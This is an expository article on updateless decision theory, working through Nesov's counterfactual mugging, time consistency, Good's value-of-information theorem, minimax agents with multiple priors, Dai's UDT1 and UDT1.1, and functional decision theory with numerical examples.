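# Updateless decision theory: how it values news after it arrives, and whether ignoring other branches is time-inconsistent

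## A lost coin toss and two ways of using the news

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a family of proposals about how a rational agent should act on what it learns. It belongs to decision theory, the study of which choice is best for an agent with given beliefs and goals. On the usual account, an agent that learns a fact revises its probabilities and picks the act that looks best given the new ones. An updateless agent instead works out which complete plan looked best before it learned the fact, then does what that plan prescribes for its current situation. Wei Dai set out the first version in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) on LessWrong, an online discussion forum.

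Earlier that year, on the same forum, Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) had described a case in which the two ways of choosing give opposite answers. Omega, an honest being that can predict what people will do, tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay the $100 on tails. Should the agent pay?

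Throughout, Omega asks for money when the coin lands tails, as in Nesov's post. In the short program Dai uses to model the case, the request comes on heads and the reward on tails.

### The sum before the toss and the sum after it

Each way the coin can land, heads or tails, is a *branch*. The agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it holds before the news arrives, here 0.5 for each branch. A *policy* specifies which act to take after each possible observation. Since Omega asks for nothing on heads, the only policies to compare are paying when asked and refusing when asked.

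To compare them the agent needs *expected utility*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines as a probability-weighted average of the utilities of the possible outcomes. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and for simplicity one dollar can count as one unit. The policy of paying then comes to

0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950

and the policy of refusing comes to 0, because no money changes hands in either branch. An expected utility of this kind, calculated with the prior over all the branches, is the *policy value*.

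Now the coin has landed tails. The standard way to take in such news is *conditionalisation*, or updating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes this as setting the probability of every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then rescaling the others by a common factor so that they sum to one. Heads falls to 0 and tails doubles from 0.5 to 1. The comparison changes under these revised probabilities, called the *posterior*, because paying is now worth −100 and refusing is worth 0.

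| Policy | Result on tails | Result on heads | Policy value (prior) | Expected utility after tails (posterior) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | 4,950 | −100 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | 0 | 0 |

Both calculations use the same results for the two branches and differ only in the weights, which are 0.5 and 0.5 for the policy value and 1 and 0 for the last column. An updating agent decides by the last column and keeps its money, while an updateless agent decides by the policy value and pays.

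Treating dollars as utility makes little difference here. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) states the condition more generally as 0.5 × U(−$100) + 0.5 × U(+$10,000) > 0, where U is the agent's utility for a gain or loss. An agent that values each additional dollar less than the last still meets this condition, unless losing $100 would be at least as bad for it as gaining $10,000 would be good.

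The reversal between the two sums is a failure of *time consistency* (economists usually say dynamic consistency), which requires that the plan an agent judges best at the outset still be best in its judgment at each later step. The updating agent values paying at 4,950 more than refusing before the toss and at 100 less after tails, although its tastes have not changed and it has handled the evidence correctly. The idea of time consistency is older than the Omega problem. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, note its prominence in debates about whether certain attitudes to risk and ambiguity are rational, and extend the discussion to preferences for fairness. Much of the dispute over UDT is about whether time inconsistency is a fault in an agent.

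### How much depends on Omega

Omega is a *predictor*, a party that forecasts what the agent would do and acts on the forecast. Its forecasts need only be slightly better than a coin toss for paying to be the better policy, though Nesov makes it infallible, which strikes many readers as a cheat. Suppose the forecast is right with probability q, whichever policy the agent has. Paying then has an expected value of −50 + 5,000q dollars. Refusing has an expected value of 5,000(1 − q) dollars, because a mistaken forecast would send the $10,000 to a refuser. Paying is therefore better when q exceeds 0.505.

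The predictor can also be an ordinary person. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a card game that they regard as equivalent to Nesov's case. In the game's single round, Alice draws a High or Low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars, so she wants p to be as small as possible, while Bob's losses are set so that he does best by stating what he believes.

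Alice draws Low. If she shows the card, Bob states 0 and she loses nothing, which is the best result she could have. But Bob reasons well about Alice. If she is someone who shows low cards, he will infer that any hidden card is high and state 1, which costs her a dollar. Showing low cards therefore loses her nothing half the time and a dollar the other half, an average of 50 cents. If she always hides her card, Bob can do no better than 0.5, and she loses 25 cents whatever she draws. Before the draw, hiding is the better policy. Once she has drawn Low, hiding the card costs her 25 cents, and the policy would have benefited her only if she had drawn High.

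I find this version useful mainly because it takes away the suspicion of a trick.

Alice's problem comes from her own wish to keep a secret from someone who knows her well, not from an odd offer.

### Why causal and evidential agents both refuse

Philosophers have two leading accounts of how to calculate the expected utility of an act. Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an act by the outcomes it causes, while evidential decision theory (EDT) rates it by the outcomes it is evidence for. The two can disagree when an act is evidence for something it does not cause. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left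 it empty. An EDT agent takes only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. A CDT agent takes both, because the choice cannot change what is in the closed box, and the two boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the closed one.

CDT and EDT agents could split in the same way over Omega's request before the news, but once they know that the coin fell tails, both refuse to pay. For a CDT agent, paying only causes the loss of $100. An EDT agent may grant that its paying is excellent evidence that Omega would have paid out on heads, but it now gives heads a probability of zero, so that payout adds nothing to the expected value of paying. Both refuse at least if they are sure that they are really facing Omega and are not part of a simulation that Omega runs to make its forecast.

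So the dispute between CDT and EDT is separate from the one over updating. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes the separation precise with diagrams that represent both an agent's decision and the rule that produces it. To act as it would ideally have committed itself to act, an agent must select a decision rule instead of a single decision, and it must also stop conditioning on its observations. Selecting a rule alone makes no difference in Nesov's case, because an agent that compared whole policies but still conditioned on tails would score paying at −100 and refusing at 0, so it would still refuse to pay. The paper adds that it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which selecting rules would change what an agent chooses if it still conditions on its observations.

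### What Nesov's stipulations rule out

Several ordinary reasons for paying would satisfy an updating agent too, and Nesov closes them off.

The agent will never meet Omega or be offered such a deal again. If the deal were repeated, $100 would be a small amount to pay for a reputation that could bring in $10,000 on later tosses.

Nothing else will happen differently as a result of the choice. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* showed, perhaps without meaning to, how much work this does. In the commenter's story you come home to learn that a lottery van has called while you were out, with two $100 tickets left and a $10,000 prize on one of them. Your neighbour Bob bought a ticket on your behalf and picked the wrong one. Now he would like his $100 back. Some readers thought that you plainly owe it to him. Others answered that you have a long friendship with Bob to look after, and that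 you would want him to do you similar favours in future. Those are benefits still to come, and an updating agent can count them. Omega offers none. (Another reader pointed out that Bob's purchase, unlike Omega's reward, did not clearly depend on whether you would repay him after a loss.)

The agent also cannot bind itself in advance, because it first hears of the game after the coin has landed. Someone who knew earlier could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party for refusing Omega. After tails, paying would then cost $100 and refusing $1,000, so an updating agent would pay even without UDT. For the same reason, the agent never calculated the expected value of 4,950 before the toss, though it would have if someone had told it about the game in time. This is why Demski and Garrabrant describe UDT in the conditional, as doing what one's earlier self would have committed to do.

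Because Omega is honest, the agent has no reason to suspect that there was no coin or no $10,000. In a postscript, Nesov makes the coin deterministic to address readers who accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On that view, a quantum coin lands heads in some worlds and tails in others, and an agent might pay for the sake of its counterparts in the heads worlds. Nesov's coin lands tails in practically all worlds. Heads was possible only in the sense that no one knew beforehand how the coin would land, so there are practically no counterparts for the payment to benefit.

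Under these conditions, paying the $100 brings no actual benefit to anyone. Nesov accepts this and asks whether giving up the money for "only counterfactual benefit" can be an example of winning.

### The updateless agent knows that the coin fell tails

An updateless agent that sees the coin land tails is certain that it landed tails, although the word "updateless" suggests that the agent ignores evidence or still believes the odds are fifty-fifty. Its policy prescribes paying on tails, so it needs the observation to know that it should pay. If offered a simple side bet on how the coin landed, it would bet on tails like anyone else.

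An updateless agent does not let the result of the toss change the quantity it maximises, which is still the policy value with heads weighted at 0.5. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose own unpublished theory had prompted Dai to write, made this point in a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. He wrote that an updateless agent should never need to remain ignorant of anything. It may pass up the act that is best in the branch it ends up in, but it denies that choosing such acts was ever the principle of rational choice. The post's author, who is sceptical of how much updatelessness can solve, agreed that such an agent does learn.

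The updating agent and the updateless agent can thus agree on every fact in the case, including both sums, and still do opposite things. When do their methods lead to the same act? When they don't, what feature of the situation explains the difference, and how large is it? And which agent is rational, the one that keeps its $100 or the one that hands it over?

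## When learning carries out the original plan

In most decisions an updating agent and an updateless agent do the same thing. A doctor who reads a test result, revises her diagnosis and picks the best treatment will usually give the treatment she would have chosen for that result in a plan written before the test. This agreement has a short proof, but one step fails in Nesov's case.

### Planning one observation at a time

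Suppose that an agent will make one of several possible observations and then act. Write o for an observation, s for a state of the world and π for a policy, so that π(o) is the act the policy prescribes after o. The utility u depends on the act and the state. The policy value is then

V(π) = Σₒ Σₛ P(o and s) × u(π(o), s)

The probability of o and s together is P(o) × P(s | o), where P(s | o) is the probability that the agent gives to s after conditionalising on o. Substituting this and collecting the terms for each observation gives

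V(π) = Σₒ P(o) × E[u(π(o), state) | o]

The expectation in each term is the expected utility that an updating agent would calculate for the act π(o) after observing o. The planner's total therefore already includes each expected utility the updating agent might later calculate, weighted by the probability of observing o.

The act π(o) appears only in the term for o. If the agent changes its plan for one observation, the other terms don't change, so it can find the best policy by maximising each term separately. Within a term, P(o) multiplies every act's expected utility by the same positive number, which doesn't affect their ranking. The best act to plan for o is therefore the one with the highest expected utility after o. An agent that waits for the observation, updates on it and then maximises expected utility will carry out the best policy without ever working it out.

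The argument also runs backwards. If a policy prescribed anything worse after an observation that might occur, substituting the better act would raise the total, so that policy was not the best one. (An observation with probability zero adds nothing to the total, and the planner has no reason to care what its policy prescribes there.)

This depends on *separability*, the condition that the payoff in a branch doesn't depend on what the agent would do in other branches. The probabilities also must not depend on the agent's policy. Medical decisions normally meet both conditions. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) uses a medical example in which the doctor's loss depends on the disease and the treatment, and the symptoms matter only because they help her choose.

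This example uses invented numbers to compare the two calculations. One patient in ten has a disease. A test comes back positive for 90 per cent of those with the disease and 20 per cent of those without it. The doctor can treat or wait. An ill patient's outcome is worth 60 with treatment and 0 without. A healthy patient's outcome is worth 90 with treatment, because of side effects, and 100 without. The table shows how much each act would add to the policy value after each test result.

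| Act | Positive result (probability 0.27) | Negative result (probability 0.73) |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.09 × 60 + 0.18 × 90 = 21.6 | 0.01 × 60 + 0.72 × 90 = 65.4 |
| Wait | 0.09 × 0 + 0.18 × 100 = 18.0 | 0.01 × 0 + 0.72 × 100 = 72.0 |

A policy's value is the sum of one entry from each column. Treating everyone is worth 87, treating no one 90, treating only the positives 93.6 and treating only the negatives 83.4. The doctor who plans ahead will therefore treat only the positives.

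A doctor could instead make no plan and decide after seeing the result. If it is positive, the probability of disease rises from 0.1 to 0.09/0.27, or one third. Treating is then worth 80 and waiting 66.7, so she treats. If it is negative, the probability falls to about 0.014, treating is worth 89.6 and waiting 98.6, so she waits. Each of these values is the corresponding table entry divided by the probability at the head of its column, so the two acts rank in the same order as in the table.

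We can't draw up such a table for the lost coin toss, because the payoff in the heads column depends on what the agent would do on tails. It is 5,000 if the agent would pay on tails and 0 if it would not. The act π(tails) therefore appears in both terms of the sum, and choosing it to maximise the tails term alone can lower the total. Alice's card game has the same structure, since what Bob infers from a hidden card depends on what she would have done with a low one.

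Where separability holds, updating is the only way of responding to news that always keeps an agent to its plans. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) show that if an agent maximises expected utility and adopts new probabilities after each possible piece of news, time consistency requires it to get those probabilities by conditionalising. A doctor who still put the probability of disease at 0.1 after a positive result would wait, because with these payoffs treatment is worthwhile only above 1/7. She would then lose the 3.6 points that the test makes possible.

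Hanany and Klibanoff call time consistency the primary justification for updating. Nesov's case is therefore awkward for defenders of updating, because updating there makes the agent abandon the original plan.

### Predicting the colours of balls without updating

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* gives an example, based on one of Yudkowsky's, in which an algorithm that never conditionalises makes the same predictions as an agent that does. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Someone draws them one at a time without replacement, and before each draw the algorithm must state a probability that the next ball is red. Its score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. A probability of 1 scores 0, a probability of one half scores −1, and the score falls without limit as the probability approaches 0.

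A policy here maps the list of colours drawn so far to a prediction. The algorithm in *Towards a New Decision Theory* looks for the policy with the highest average score over all possible orders of the balls.

Consider its prediction after a single red ball, and call it p. Half of all the orders begin with white, and in those the algorithm never has to give this prediction. In the half that begin with red, four of the nine remaining balls are red. The part of the average score that depends on p is therefore

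½ × [4/9 × log₂ p + 5/9 × log₂ (1 − p)]

This is largest where 4/p = 5/(1 − p), which gives p = 4/9. A Bayesian gets the same number by ruling out the orders that begin with white and rescaling the rest. The algorithm keeps the ½ instead of rescaling, but the ½ multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't affect the best p. The same reasoning applies after any other sequence of draws, so the best prediction is always the number of red balls remaining divided by the total remaining.

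Dai prints a sample run in which the balls come out red, red, white, white, red, red, red and then white three times. The predicted probabilities of red are 0.5, 0.444, 0.375, 0.429, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, followed by three zeros once the red balls have run out. The final score is about −7.98. Any other order would have given the same score, because all 252 colour sequences are equally likely and the probabilities assigned to the colours drawn always multiply to 1/252. Answering 0.5 every time would score −10.

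The algorithm needs no information about ratios. Dai suggests it could generate random functions from histories to predictions, compute the average score of each, and repeat this many times until it finds one close to the best.

Dai also explains when such an algorithm can safely leave a possible world out of its calculation. The algorithm must never receive its current input in that world, and what happens there must be logically independent of its output. The orders that begin with white meet both conditions. In the lost coin toss, the heads world meets the first condition but not the second, because Omega's forecast makes what happens there depend on the algorithm's output, so the algorithm has to include that world.

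### Good's theorem on free information

Without the test, the doctor would have to choose one row of the table for everybody, and the better row, waiting, adds up to 90. With the test, she can take the larger entry from each column and get 93.6. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, in general, an agent's expected utility is never lower if it makes an observation before choosing than if it chooses at once, provided that making the observation doesn't itself reduce utility.

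Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. A horse may have one probability of winning given that a champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and much else about the race. Ayer asked why we should use the second probability when betting if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the answer back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a proof in Leonard Savage's 1954 book on statistics.

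For the proof, let f(o, a) stand for P(o) × E[u(a, state) | o], the entry in the table for act a and observation o. The two options are worth

choosing now: maxₐ Σₒ f(o, a)

looking first: Σₒ maxₐ f(o, a)

Let a* be the best act to choose now. For each observation, the best act given that observation scores at least as high as a*, so maxₐ f(o, a) ≥ f(o, a*). Adding these inequalities over all the observations gives the theorem. The two values are equal only if a* remains among the best acts after every observation that might occur. For example, a test has no value to the doctor if none of its possible results would change the treatment.

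An agent who chooses now can only choose a policy that prescribes the same act whatever the agent observes, while looking first also allows policies that prescribe different acts for different observations. Ahmed and Salow conclude in *Don't Look Now* that the real benefit comes from making one's act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking is only one way to do so. For example, someone betting on a possibly biased coin could program a computer to bet heads if the coin is made of one metal and tails if it is made of another. The bettor would get all the benefit of the information without learning which metal it was.

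### What Good's proof takes for granted

Looking does not always bring that benefit. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, identifies two obvious assumptions in the proof. The answer must not affect how good each act would be in a given state, and the agent must be certain that it will later conditionalise and maximise expected utility. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, had illustrated the second assumption with a compulsive loser, who updates correctly on the experiment's result and then picks the worst act available. Skyrms adds that the experiment must not interfere with the thing it tests. His example is a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry for later use, but lights it to check that it is dry and so uses it up.

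Schwarz thinks the theorem is false even if one grants the assumptions about the answer and the later choice, and he gives four counterexamples. In the simplest, you would rather read a crime novel than a biography, and someone offers to tell you first who the villain is. You should decline, since the answer would spoil the novel. Your enjoyment depends on whether you know who the villain is, not on who it is. Anyone who learns the answer also learns that they know it, but a calculation that conditionalises only on "the butler did it" leaves this out.

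Looking can also be evidence about a prediction. In another of Schwarz's cases, a reliable predictor has forecast whether you will look out of the window to check for rain. If she predicted that you would, she put $1 in a black box and left a white box empty. If she predicted that you wouldn't, she put $2 in the white box and left the black one empty. You may take one box. You think the two forecasts equally likely, so you now value the white box at $1 and the black box at 50 cents. If you don't look, you will take the white box. If you do look, you will become confident that she predicted it and take the black box. A CDT agent will prefer not to look, although looking is free and the weather has nothing to do with the money. Skyrms had argued that a suitably formulated causal theory preserves Good's theorem, and Schwarz takes cases like this one as a sign that the argument goes wrong.

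An EDT agent already faces this trouble in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent may look into the closed box before choosing, and the predictor took this offer into account in her forecast. Skyrms expects the agent to refuse, because it would take both boxes whatever it saw, so looking would be strong evidence that the closed box is empty. Schwarz shows that Good's formula can nevertheless give looking a value of nearly $1,001,000. An agent that is confident it will decline the offer and take only the closed box is also confident that the million is there, and the formula weights the possible results of looking by that confidence. The value is plainly wrong because the formula uses a single set of probabilities for what the agent would see, and here those probabilities change with the decision to look.

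Ahmed and Salow find a different weak point in the derivation, which assumes that each state of affairs leads to exactly one observation and that the agent can tell which one it has made. Suppose instead that you glance at an unmarked clock with a single hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, and you can only judge its position to within one place on either side. If the hand points at 52, you learn that it points at 51, 52 or 53. But you can't tell that this is exactly what you have learned, because for all you know the hand points at 53, in which case you would have learned that it points at 52, 53 or 54.

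You can bet on "odd" or "even", and each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Before looking, you give each a probability of one half and buy neither. If the hand is at 52, your glance leaves two odd positions and one even one possible, so "odd" now has a probability of two thirds and you buy the losing bet. If the hand is at an odd position, you buy "even" and lose in the same way. You therefore know in advance that looking will lose you 60 cents. Whether human perception ever works like this is controversial, as Ahmed and Salow admit, but they need only the point that Good's theorem relies on it not working this way.

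### Agents with more than one prior

Some agents cannot settle on a single prior. A common proposal is that such an agent should hold a set of probability distributions and follow the *minimax* rule, which picks the policy whose largest expected loss under any distribution in the set is smallest. Grünwald and Halpern show that an agent that follows this rule can be time-inconsistent when it updates, even if its payoffs are separable and nobody is predicting what it will do.

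In their example, the agent has to guess a hidden digit, 0 or 1, and loses one point if it guesses wrong. It knows that the digit is 1 with probability 2/3. Before guessing, it will see a signal, also 0 or 1, but it has no idea how the signal relates to the digit. The two might always match, always differ or be unrelated, so the agent's set contains every distribution that fits what it knows.

Before the agent sees the signal, its best policy is to guess 1 regardless of the signal. This policy has an expected loss of 1/3 under every distribution in the set. No policy can guarantee a smaller expected loss, because the signal may be independent of the digit, in which case the agent can do no better than guess the more likely digit.

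If the signal is 0, the digit is certainly 0 if signal and digit always match, and certainly 1 if they always differ. After the agent conditionalises each distribution in its set, the probability that the digit is 1 could be anything from 0 to 1. Guessing either digit has a worst-case expected loss of 1, while tossing a fair coin to decide has an expected loss of 1/2 whatever the digit is, so the agent tosses a coin. It would do the same if the signal were 1, so it can foresee before looking that it will abandon a policy with an expected loss of 1/3 for one with an expected loss of 1/2.

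The derivation breaks down here because the agent's worst-case distribution depends on the signal it sees. If it plans to guess 1, the worst case after a signal of 0 is that the signal and digit always match, and the worst case after a signal of 1 is that they always differ. Both cannot be true, since the digit would then always be 0. When the agent plans ahead, it must evaluate the whole policy against one distribution at a time, and the worst total loss is smaller than the sum of the worst losses for each signal. An agent with a single prior uses the same distribution before and after the signal, so the inconsistency cannot arise.

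Grünwald and Halpern do not think the agent is really inconsistent. They treat the minimax rule as a strategy against a bookie who picks the distribution that will hurt the agent most. Guessing 1 is right both before and after the signal if the bookie must pick before it appears, while tossing a coin is right at both times if he can wait until he has seen it. The agent changes its mind only if it changes its view of which game it is playing. This diagnosis is fair, but as they acknowledge, most agents face no bookie and just don't know which distribution is correct, so they have little basis for choosing which game to imagine.

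They also give a condition under which the conflict disappears, called *rectangularity*, which they take from the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider. A set of distributions is rectangular if it contains every combination of its members' probabilities of the following kind. The probabilities of the signals come from one distribution in the set, and the probabilities given each signal come from any distribution in the set, possibly a different one for each signal. If the set is rectangular and every distribution in it gives each signal some chance of appearing, the policies that are best beforehand are exactly those that are best afterwards. In the example, however, adding all the missing combinations would expand the set to include every possible distribution. The agent would then toss a coin from the start, which is consistent, but it would have lost its knowledge that the digit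 is 1 two times in three.

The inconsistency can arise without such extreme ignorance. Hanany and Klibanoff describe an urn of 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Their agent thinks that the probability of red lies between 1/4 and 5/12. It prefers a bet on "red or yellow", which has a probability of exactly 2/3, to a bet on "black or yellow", which might have a probability as low as 7/12. Then it learns that the ball is not yellow. The lowest probability of red is now 3/7 and the lowest probability of black is 4/9, so it switches to black. Before the news, the bet on "red or yellow" was safe because fewer red balls would have meant more yellow ones, but yellow balls can no longer make up for a shortage of red.

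Here each payoff still depends only on the colour and the bet, but when the agent values a bet in one branch, it considers what it would have received in another. Economists dispute whether rational preferences may do this. According to Galanis (2021), an agent with such preferences must relax either time consistency or consequentialism, the requirement that its preferences after the news not depend on past acts, forgone payoffs or events that did not happen. Hanany and Klibanoff relax consequentialism. Their agent conditionalises only some of the distributions in its set, selecting them based on the bet it chose and the alternatives it had, so that it still ranks the original bet best.

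## How an updateless agent computes its choice

Hanany and Klibanoff's agent changes how it conditionalises so that it keeps to its original bet, while Dai's agent never conditionalises and so keeps to its original plan. *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes Dai's agent as a computer program, so a reader can follow its calculation line by line.

The agent's decision algorithm, S, can read its own source code. It takes a string X containing all its memories and sensory data and returns a string Y, which is its decision. Its designer has also given it a list of programs, each representing a way the world might be. Some of these programs call S as a subroutine, passing it an input and continuing according to what it returns. S also has a utility function over the programs' execution histories, which are the complete records of how they run.

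Treating worlds as programs makes it fairly clear what a decision can change. If S returns Y on input X, every program that calls S with X receives Y. Another program might call a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S, or only the first bit of that output. The choice of Y then affects that program too, even though it never calls S. Dai calls these wider effects logical consequences.

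When S receives an input X, it estimates, for each possible output Y, how probable every combination of execution histories would be if it returned Y on input X. It multiplies each probability by the utility of that combination and adds up the results, then returns the output with the highest total. S usually can't work out everything that follows from its choice, so the estimates come from a component that Dai calls a "mathematical intuition".

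### The lost coin toss as a program

Dai's program for Nesov's case, with heads and tails exchanged to match the version used here, starts with $100 in the agent's account. If the coin lands tails, the program calls S with the input "tails" and deducts $100 if S returns "give $100". If the coin lands heads, the program instead runs a separate routine that forecasts what S would return on "tails", and adds $10,000 if the forecast is "give $100". The agent weights the tails run and the heads run at 0.5 each.

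| Output of S on "tails" | Balance after tails | Balance after heads | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | 100 |

The sums differ by 4,950, as the two policy values did earlier, and S returns "give $100".

The table assumes that Omega never errs, but S has to judge Omega's accuracy by examining the forecasting routine. Dai requires only that paying make a forecast of payment more likely by "a sufficiently large margin", and with these payoffs any margin over one percentage point is enough.

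### What replaces updating

S keeps both weights at 0.5 and uses the input "tails" only to identify which output it is choosing. An updating agent would condition on "tails" before comparing the outputs.

S can still ignore most of the worlds on its list. Suppose that it also cares about a world where Omega never appears and the balance stays at $100. Let this world have a weight of 0.2 and the heads and tails runs 0.4 each. The totals are then

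paying: 0.2 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 10,100 = 4,060

refusing: 0.2 × 100 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 100 = 100

The world without Omega adds 20 to both totals, so S can leave it out without affecting the comparison. An updating agent would leave out both that world and the heads run, because Omega's request reduces their probabilities to zero. S has to keep the heads run because its payoff depends on the forecast of what S will do.

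### Two copies that must choose differently

In 2010 Dai described a case that his procedure gets wrong. Omega copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and offers each a choice between A and B. The copies can't communicate. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

The copy that receives the input 1 has to estimate what the other copy will do if the first returns A. Suppose it concludes that the other, which runs the same algorithm, will also return A. By symmetry, the other would return B if the first returned B, so both outputs look worthless, and the copies get nothing whichever they choose. Suppose instead it concludes that the other will return B. By symmetry, the other would return A if the first returned B, so both outputs look worth $10 and the first copy might as well return A. But the other copy reasons the same way and also returns A, so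 again they get nothing.

The procedure fails because it chooses one entry of the policy at a time, while the value of each entry depends on the other. Dai's revised version, UDT1.1 (he now calls the original UDT1), sets the input aside and first compares complete mappings from inputs to outputs:

| Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Each copy receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
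| B | A | $10 |

Two mappings tie for best, but the tie is now harmless because both copies run the same code and so choose the same mapping. If they choose the one in the third row, copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B.

The remedy depends on the copies having the same source code and the same preferences. Dai was less hopeful about agents with different goals. He reasoned that if considering the logical links between choices doesn't always coordinate two copies of one agent, it may not be enough to bring agents with different goals to a fair outcome.

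### The rule in McAllister's notation

McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a compact statement of both versions. Let f be a mapping from inputs to outputs, and let E be a sequence of execution histories, one for each program on the agent's list. M(f, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the agent implemented f, and U(E) is the utility of their doing so. UDT1.1 calculates

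EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

for every available mapping. It then finds the best one,

f* = argmax_f EU(f)

and on receiving the input X it returns f*(X).

The input appears only in this last step, so the agent can do the entire calculation before it observes anything. If it remembers f*, it never has to calculate an expected utility again. The 2009 version instead uses M(X, Y, E), the probability of E if the algorithm returns Y on input X, so it needs a new calculation for each input.

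M contains information about both the prior and the link between the agent's policy and Omega's forecast. Suppose we write Nesov's case as one program that includes the coin toss, with a perfect Omega. Under the policy of paying, a history in which the coin lands tails and the agent loses $100 has probability 0.5, and one in which it lands heads and the agent gains $10,000 also has probability 0.5. Under the policy of refusing, the history with the $10,000 gain has probability 0. The probabilities of 0.5 come from the prior, and the drop to 0 comes from the link between the policy and Omega's forecast. EU(f) is then the policy value.

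Dai's own program puts the prior in the agent's utility function. It has a separate run for each side of the coin, and the utility function weights each run by one half, which represents how much the agent cares about what happens in that run. The total is the same as when the halves are treated as probabilities.

### Choosing a policy while still updating

UDT1.1 chooses a policy instead of an act, and it doesn't condition on the observation. The examples so far test these two changes separately. In the copying case, an agent that learns its number is 1 can't rule out any branch, because copy 2 exists as well. The 2009 procedure fails there because it doesn't choose a whole policy. In Nesov's case, the agent has a choice on only one input, so choosing an output for that input is the same as choosing a policy. The 2009 procedure pays because it doesn't condition on tails.

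*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* shows what happens when an agent makes only one of the two changes. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside. This cuts the arrows into it and can affect only what lies downstream. A *mechanised* graph adds a node for each variable, representing the mechanism that determines how the variable responds to its inputs. For a decision, this node is the agent's decision rule, which is its policy in a problem with one decision.

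One of the paper's examples is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The first box holds $1,000. The predictor, who is right 99 per cent of the time, has put $1,000,000 in the second box if she predicted that the agent, on seeing the million, would leave the $1,000 behind. The agent sees the million. In the graph, the agent's rule influences both its act and the prediction. The prediction also influences the act, because the agent sees what is in the box. The payoff depends on the prediction and the act.

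The table compares the values an agent would calculate if it reasoned by interventions on this graph. Before looking, the agent gave probability p to the box being full.

| What the agent varies | Does it condition on seeing the million? | Leave the $1,000 | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its act | Yes | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Its act | No | 1,000,000p | 1,000,000p + 1,000 |
| Its rule | Yes | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
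| Its rule | No | 990,010 | 11,000 |

An agent that varies only its act removes the arrow from its rule to the act, so the prediction stays the same for every act it considers. Taking both boxes then looks $1,000 better, whether or not the agent conditions on what it sees.

Varying the rule changes the prediction. But if the agent also conditions on the million being in the box, it holds the contents fixed, so the prediction can no longer affect the payoff. A rule of taking both boxes then pays $1,001,000, even if the agent realises that someone with that rule would see a full box only through a rare error by the predictor.

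In the last row, the agent counts the cases where the box is empty. The rule of leaving the $1,000 behind on seeing the million, and taking it otherwise, is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010. The rule of always taking both is worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000. The paper's main reason for preferring the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection" is that an agent can select a rule and still take both boxes.

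### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) is closely related to UDT. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares propose that an agent should think of its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and choose the output that would lead to the best outcome. Levinstein and Soares defend the theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), published in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

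FDT relies on *subjunctive dependence*. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends subjunctively on that function. Two calculators will both display 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. A good predictor likewise has an accurate model of the agent's decision function, so an FDT agent doesn't imagine its choice changing while the prediction stays the same.

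Yudkowsky and Soares define the theory as

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

Here P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph of what depends on what, x is the observation and V is the value of the outcome. The operator *do* marks an intervention. On the right-hand side, the agent intervenes on a node in G that represents its decision function's output given x. CDT instead intervenes on the physical act and conditions on x.

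The formula does not condition on the observation, which the FDT agent uses only to identify the node to intervene on. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, one node represents the function's output on seeing a full box and another its output on seeing an empty one. An agent that sees a full box considers changes to the first node. When it imagines taking both boxes, it also imagines that it would probably have seen an empty box. It calculates the values in the last row of the table and leaves the $1,000 behind.

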